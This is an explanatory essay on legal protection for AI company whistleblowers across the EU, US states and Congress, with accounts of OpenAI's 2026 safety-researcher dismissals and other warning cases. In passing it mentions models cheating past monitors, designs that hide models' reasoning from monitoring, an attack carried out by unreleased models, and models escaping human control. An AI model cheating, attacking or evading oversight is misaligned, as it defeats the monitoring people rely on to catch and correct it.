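### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects far more people. Each member country has passed its own law to carry it out, so the details vary. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Directive to cover people who report breaches of that Act.

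The Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, self-employed contractors, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. That includes all three of the invented employees and an evaluator at an outside testing firm. Someone who works in San Francisco for an American company would probably struggle to use it, because the national laws mainly protect people who work in Europe.

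The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the fields the law lists, which include product safety, transport safety and consumer protection. A reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen is enough, so a warning about a planned release can qualify. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it is technically lawful.

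The law does not protect a warning just because it concerns a danger. The evaluator can cite the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The engineer has to argue that her patch breaks product-safety or consumer law. The contractor has a case only if the company used the dropped test to meet a duty under the AI Act, because dropping it might then defeat the Act's purpose.

An employee may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel, and the Directive sets time limits for answers:

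- The company acknowledges the report within seven days.
- It tells the employee what it has done or plans to do within three months of that acknowledgement.
- An outside authority also has three months, or six where the case justifies it.

An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She may also go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation. A developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model is arguably creating a risk of irreversible damage. The argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because the company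 can roll it back.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can reply with questions through the tool. Someone who reported a breach of the AI Act before August 2026 could not rely on Article 87 for protection, but the Directive might still have protected them if the same facts fell within another field on its list.

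If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. Each country must provide full compensation and some form of interim relief, under its own rules.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, has no employee protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that it "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely." An earlier version, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), banned retaliation against employees and, according to the California committee, contractors as well.

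New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, fills much of the gap. Legislators widened it in 2021. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that the law now protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, so she doesn't have to identify an illegal act or predict 50 deaths. It also covers former employees and independent contractors.

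The product engineer is therefore better off under New York's ordinary law than under the law California wrote for AI companies. She could still lose, because a court might decide that injuries to a few users are not a danger to the public. It would help her case to estimate how many of the chatbot's users have diabetes, rather than mention only the two or three she has in mind.

Section 740 normally requires an employee to try to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip that step if, for example, she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. She has two years to sue, and a court can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. The law doesn't require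 the company to investigate or answer her warning.

Illinois has followed California more closely. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of its operational requirements begin by 2028. A Senate amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly defined covered employees in nearly the same words as California. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries in SB 315, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an advance on California.

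Illinois may give employees less protection. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law creates no private right of action, which suggests that an employee could not sue under it. She might have to rely on the Attorney General, whose Workplace Rights Hotline takes these reports, or on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, that act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

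### Federal law and the bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects employees of AI companies, but some older laws cover particular kinds of reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report shareholder fraud at public companies. An evaluator could use it if her employer told investors a model was safe while hiding test results that showed otherwise.

The carmaker's engineer who objected to build 212 has stronger legal protection than anyone at an AI company. A federal statute (49 U.S.C. 30171) protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and dealers who report a defect to their employer or the Department of Transportation, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths. She has this protection because Congress wrote a law for her industry, although a wrong insulin dose can be as harmful as brakes that engage late.

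Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a comparable law for AI, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), in May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that AIWI published in support of the bill, explain what it would do:

- It covers current and former employees and independent contractors.
- They need a reasonable belief that the company has broken a federal law connected with AI, or has failed to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology.
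- They may report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, the Attorney General, a regulator or Congress.
- An employee who suffers retaliation can recover her job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The bill would forbid companies to retaliate, but would not require them to set up a reporting channel or answer a report by a deadline. The words "appropriately respond" could also leave employees unprotected. If the company held one meeting about the engineer's insulin warning and then released the patch, its lawyers could argue that it had responded and that the law did not protect her. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase.

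Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain.

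Congress could also take protection away by overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that would suspend for three years state rules on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The contents list of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), includes a section against retaliation, so employees would not necessarily be worse off.

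The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, though Obernolte had not yet agreed. That version would presumably leave SB 53's employee provisions alone unless the federal ones were stronger. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, partly by threatening to withhold funds (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an employee in California can still rely on SB 53 unless Congress or a court displaces it.

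### Who has protection where

The table assumes that each person works in the place named and reports first to a manager.

| | Evaluator who fears mass deaths | Engineer who expects a few injuries | Contractor who sees a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Yes, under SB 53 | Only if she reasonably believes the patch breaks a law | No |
| **European Union** | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Probably, if the patch would break product-safety or consumer law | Only if dropping the test defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
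| **New York** | Yes, under the general law | Probably, if a court accepts that the public is in danger | Only if the missing test creates a substantial danger |
| **Illinois, from January 2027** | Yes | Probably, under the general law | Probably not |
| **S.1792, if Congress passes it** | Yes, unless the company responded "appropriately" | Probably, on the same condition | No, unless the missing test leaves a substantial danger |

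The contractor has the least protection because California's law does not cover him, and the law elsewhere often covers him but not reports of what he saw. If the company had published the same promise in its SB 53 framework, breaking it would be illegal and the law would protect an employee who reported it, but it still would not protect him.

His best option may be to tell an employee whom the law does cover, such as the evaluator, who could then report the missing test herself. This does more to get the warning heard than to protect him, since the company may work out who told her.

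### Speaking, refusing and stopping

SB 53 protects the evaluator when she speaks but gives her no right to refuse to work on the release. California's section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. New York's section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is a substantial danger to the public. S.1792 doesn't protect refusals, and Gitau and colleagues recommend adding protection for employees who refuse orders that would break the law. The EU Directive deals with reporting, so a right to refuse has to come from national employment law.

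A refusal usually doesn't stop a release. If the engineer in New York declines to send out the insulin patch, her manager can ask a colleague to do it. Her refusal matters more if company procedure requires her signature, or if she is the only person who knows how to finish the work.

None of these laws gives an employee the power to stop a release. The temporary order available under SB 53 can restore the evaluator to her job, but it doesn't delay the model's release. The closest American equivalent is the offshore rule that lets rig workers halt a dangerous task, and no AI law has a similar provision.

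A protected report can still lead an official to act. In Europe, a report to the AI Office could eventually lead the Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest companies covered, those with annual revenue of $500 million.

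California nearly had a stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the Attorney General ask a court for an order. The evaluator's report could then have given the state grounds to stop the launch. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. Florida has since asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even if such a suit succeeded, it would take far longer than a night.

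### How wide the protection should be

The main argument for wider protection is that AI can be dangerous in ways that no law yet forbids. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help these employees because the risks they feared weren't illegal. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto reached a similar view. It gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may be clearly risky but break no law. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of such risks.

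Narrow rules also discourage people whom the law does cover. An employee who sees a problem at 4 p.m. can't easily find out by the next morning whether her job title qualifies, or whether the harm would count as one incident or 60. If she has to guess, she may say nothing. A broad rule is easier to remember, so it is more likely to influence what she does.

Gitau and colleagues would extend S.1792 to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including evaluators at outside testing organisations, who may be the first to see that a developer has published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues also recommend letting employees recover lost shares, protecting those whose visas depend on their jobs, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. For any company large enough to owe California's penalty, the maximum fine would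 be at least five times California's maximum, although California's penalty is for a different offence.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made the opposite case in a letter about SB 53, which the California committee reprinted. They argued that existing laws protect reports of illegal acts because illegality provides a clear line. They wrote that "specific and substantial danger" does not provide one, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. They also objected to special rules for one industry.

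The letter is right that the phrase is vague. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the insulin patch qualifies. But a vague threshold is mostly a problem for the employee, who bears the risk that a judge will disagree with her. New York has used similar words for every industry since 2022, and federal employees have had a comparable standard for three decades. The letter's claim that current law already covers AI safety is weaker, because it cites Sarbanes-Oxley, an act about fraud, as protecting people who report dangers to public health.

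The groups' complaint about trade secrets concerned the documents that SB 53 makes companies give to the state. Employees' reports could also reveal trade secrets, since an evaluator's evidence might include unreleased test results or details of how the company trains its models. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports made to managers, certain colleagues and government officials, and by exempting those reports from public-records requests. Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

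Trade secrets are a better reason not to protect disclosure to the public. A post that explains exactly how a model helps someone make a virus could also help readers make one. European law protects the disclosure of a trade secret only when the employee reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal the breach. An employee could usually say that a model failed its biological weapons test without publishing the questions and answers.

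Employers might also face too many disputes. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of their report, and an employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to get that protection. If a company with 5,000 employees dismisses 250 a year, and one in ten of them had raised a concern in the previous 90 days, it would have to be ready to justify 25 dismissals a year. That is a real burden, but a company that keeps proper records of poor performance should be able to manage it.

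Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley also suggests that the number of cases would be manageable. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained in 2010 that the Department of Labor had read the law too narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation cases. Those 1,600 cases amount to a few hundred a year across all public companies in the United States. The rate at AI companies could be higher, since AI researchers may be readier to object than accountants are.

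It seems right for the law to protect almost any honest warning an employee or contractor gives a manager or regulator, even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. The company can still reject the warning, so a mistaken one takes up some of its time and, at worst, leads to a lawsuit it should win. The law should set stricter conditions for going to the press, because nobody can take back a secret once it is public. A legal power to stop a release would need even stricter conditions, because a mistaken stop can hurt users as well as the company.

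## What happens when the warning is rejected

A company can handle a warning properly and still reject it. Suppose the bench runs find no fault and the reviewer approves build 212 for release, although about a 6% chance remains that the patch is dangerous. The engineer may consider that reasonable. But if she thinks the reviewer misread the logs or gave in to the launch manager, she can take the matter further, first inside the company and then outside it. The later steps usually put more pressure on the company but are also riskier for her career.

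### Objecting from inside

The easiest step for an employee whose warning is rejected is to ask for the reasons in writing. A question like "Which result persuaded you that the patch is safe?" takes a few minutes to answer. The answer may include something she didn't know, which could end the dispute, or it may reveal a mistake, such as 200 of the 500 runs having used the wrong build. Asking carries little risk, though a nervous manager may suspect that she is preparing a lawsuit and reply through a lawyer.

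An employee whose warning is rejected can appeal to someone who is not responsible for the launch date, such as a director or a safety committee. Whoever hears the appeal will review the evidence afresh and may be able to delay the release. The appeal may annoy the manager she bypassed.

A warning that reaches a company's leaders doesn't always lead to action. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI staff began raising concerns about lax security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and took them to senior leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. That change came more than three years after the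 first warnings and may not have resulted from them.

The engineer can also decline to take part. A narrow refusal is easier to defend than a broad one. If she says "I won't sign that the brakes passed, because I don't believe it", whoever signs instead will probably ask why she wouldn't. Refusing all work on the patch looks more like insubordination, and she may also lose access to the data she needs to check whether she is right.

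### Going outside

A regulator can demand documents and question managers. It will rarely act before the release, but it may force a recall or prevent the next mistake. It may also do nothing, and the company may work out who reported the danger. The engineer's legal protection depends on where she works and what kind of danger she reports.

Going public can force a company to answer when private complaints have failed. In a letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan wrote that in 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported the test. The disclosure corrected the public record but came too late to stop the test. Going public is also usually the way of raising a warning that gives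 an employee the least legal protection.

Resigning frees the employee from defending a decision she thinks is dangerous, and it may draw attention to her reasons. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such protests influence AI companies partly because the companies fear becoming less attractive to the people they want to hire. But a resignation removes someone who would have objected to the next release. In spring 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI, two of whom the company had reportedly fired. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed his team and spread its work across other groups.

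### What the company owes in return

An employee who loses the argument should get more than a polite refusal. For build 212, the reviewer might write:

- **Reasons:** "We ran 500 tests with new cables and saw no delay. We put the chance of danger at 6%. Rewriting the patch would take a month, during which the old fault would injure about 60 people."
- **Recorded dissent:** "The engineer disagrees. She thinks the fault appears only in freezing weather, which our bench cannot reproduce."
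- **What would reopen the decision:** "One confirmed report of late braking on the road, or a delay of a fifth of a second in next week's cold-weather test."
- **Later check:** "Someone outside her department will review her pay, appraisals and assignments after six months and again after a year."

The engineer should write the dissent herself, and it should go to everyone who approves the release. Otherwise the launch team may summarize a specific fear about cold weather as "some concerns about testing".

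The condition for reopening the decision is useful only if somebody looks for the evidence. Looking also helps the company learn whether it was right to reject the warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that, in late October 2026, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face attack. This supports the two employees who had warned months earlier that monitoring was inadequate, though a known attack is easier to detect.

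The later check is necessary because retaliation can be slow and hard to recognise. A manager might wait five months and then give the engineer a poor appraisal. The board should also compare how many people leave after raising warnings with the rate for all staff. If three of the 20 people who raised warnings last year have left, compared with 10% of all staff, that is weak evidence of retaliation, since three or more would leave by chance about a third of the time. If eight have left, the board should find out why.

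### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Balesni believes it fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

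The three OpenAI researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. They objected to this direction of research, not to a particular release. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the written reasoning researchers use to monitor models. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. He said he removed company secrets before sending it to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.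 METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating a leak, and according to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

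They describe being given different reasons:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Nothing was put in writing," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), adding that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking.
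- **Wang** said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

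OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitoring and outside assessors, but that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to a statement reproduced by Financial Express. It wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. It also said that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

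Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

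A letter from members of Congress cannot compel an answer. In August, OpenAI replied to an earlier letter by referring Representative Casar to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the outside investigation, according to a follow-up letter from his office. By early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had answered the October questions, or that any of the three had sued. Democrats will control the House from January, and its committees could then demand the documents by subpoena.

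### What evidence would settle the dispute

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule and still lose her job mainly because her managers were tired of her objections. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

The most direct evidence is the wording of the rules in force that summer and of the permission OpenAI gave Balesni. If the permission let him discuss monitoring but not unreleased designs, the next thing to examine is the document he sent Greenblatt. Any surviving messages would show whether Balesni or Korbak went further in conversation.

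Investigators also called in other employees. It would support the researchers if some of these employees had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company's safety work, and had kept their jobs, but it would support OpenAI if the company had dismissed everyone who used Signal that way, whatever their opinions. Notes from the investigation could show who first proposed the dismissals, and whether that person had complained about the researchers before anyone suspected a leak.

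The disappearing messages are weak evidence by themselves. Korbak says they are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, though a leaker would use them too. If 80% of innocent researchers and 95% of leakers set their messages to disappear, finding them barely raises the odds that a researcher is a leaker. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

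A court could examine the evidence if one of the researchers sued. California's SB 53 might protect what they told their managers about catastrophic risks, but probably not their conversations with METR. An independent lawyer reporting to the board could also read the evidence without publishing it. Until someone examines it, outsiders have no good way to decide who is right.

### When the evidence is a secret

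An employee often needs confidential facts to prove that her warning is correct. If she thinks a new design hides a model's reasoning, she may have to explain how the design works, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets. Even Anthropic, which agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", told its employees not to share model architectures with METR.

AI companies have good reasons to keep such secrets. In October, American authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. A developer that let every employee decide what to tell outsiders could not keep much from spies or competitors.

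But a company with full control over disclosure can also hide its mistakes. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November solve only part of this problem. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing. However, thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so they may not cover an employee's complaint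 that the company broke one. The three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise to give assessors the access an employee would have.

An employee can sometimes describe a danger without revealing anything about the model's design, for example by writing "our monitors caught 90% of cheating by the old model but only 55% by the new one." Those figures might still be confidential, so she should get written approval of the exact text before sending it to an outsider. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details. If he has a dated message approving the version Greenblatt received, it would resolve much of the argument about that document.

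OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had objected to a planning document he shared with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material.

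### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to restrict former employees' criticism even when it revealed no secrets. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he had given up his shares so he could speak freely.

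After the report, Altman apologised for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. It asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported. The letter made four requests:

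1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees have earned.
2. Employees should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Current and former staff should be free to discuss risks in public if they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not punish employees for publishing confidential information about risks once other methods have failed.

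Anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the SEC, and five senators asked the company about agreements that might have discouraged reports to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*. In their letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether it did so itself. OpenAI replied that its employees had ways to raise safety concerns, NDTV reported.

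The most progress has been on the first request, since OpenAI dropped the terms that provoked it. The second has been partly met by OpenAI's Integrity Line and the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires, but employees still have no confidential route to an independent group of experts. Staff criticise AI companies openly, in line with the third request. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. After the October dismissals, though, Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns.

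The fourth request, to protect employees who take confidential information to the press after every other method has failed, has made the least progress. SB 53 does not protect them. Companies have some reason to resist, because the employee herself would decide that every other method had failed. Their objection would be much weaker if she first had to show the evidence to an independent assessor and wait a fixed time for an answer.

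### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson objected to how OpenAI makes decisions in general. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson argued that OpenAI relies too much on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add redundant protections so that one broken part or human error does not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models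 back when necessary.

Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because few people have seen so many launches from the inside. But iterative deployment works reasonably well for a chatbot that a company can quickly roll back. His argument is much stronger for irreversible dangers, such as a model that escapes human control. The Hugging Face attack also supports him, because unreleased models carried it out and a cautious release would not have prevented it.

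Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so quickly. His essay reached people outside the company, but OpenAI lost a critic who knew its safety reports unusually well.

### What followed other warnings

AIWI has collected cases of people who took concerns about AI or technology companies to regulators or the public. By March 2026 it had published six cases with named whistleblowers:

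| Whistleblower | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| **Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" group (OpenAI, Google DeepMind)** | Companies were suppressing knowledge of AI risks | The case influenced SB 53 |
| **Lukasz Krupski (Tesla)** | Poor safety precautions and unsafe Autopilot software | Tesla recalled two million vehicles; he won two legal cases, but the dispute continues |
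| **Jack Poulson (Google)** | AI tools could help an authoritarian government watch its citizens | Google ended the product |
| **Timnit Gebru (Google)** | The company was suppressing research on the risks of language models | Google changed some internal policies and structures |
| **Frances Haugen (Meta)** | Social media algorithms were amplifying harmful content | The case influenced European and British online safety laws |
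| **Shane Jones (Microsoft)** | An image generator produced violent and harmful pictures | Microsoft changed the product; he still works there |

AIWI states that all six cases had some effect on the company, but six cases are too few to show how often warnings have an effect, and AIWI chose them from more than 70 it had found. Like the famous warnings before accidents, these are the cases people remember. AIWI also counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and almost any famous case will lead to that. It asked the whistleblowers to review their stories but did not contact the companies.

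AIWI may also give some whistleblowers too much credit. American regulators began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, almost two years before a German newspaper published the files Krupski had given it, so the recall might have happened without him.

The collection also includes 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. These come from public reports too, so they cannot show which company has the most problems. A company may appear often because its staff are more willing to talk or because more journalists cover it.

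Jones kept his job, but Gebru left Google, and she and the company disagreed about whether she had resigned or been fired. Most of the named whistleblowers had first complained inside their companies.

Poulson came closest to stopping a release. He resigned from Google in 2018 over Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China, and Google abandoned the project before launch. His resignation was not the only pressure on Google, since many of his colleagues had protested too.
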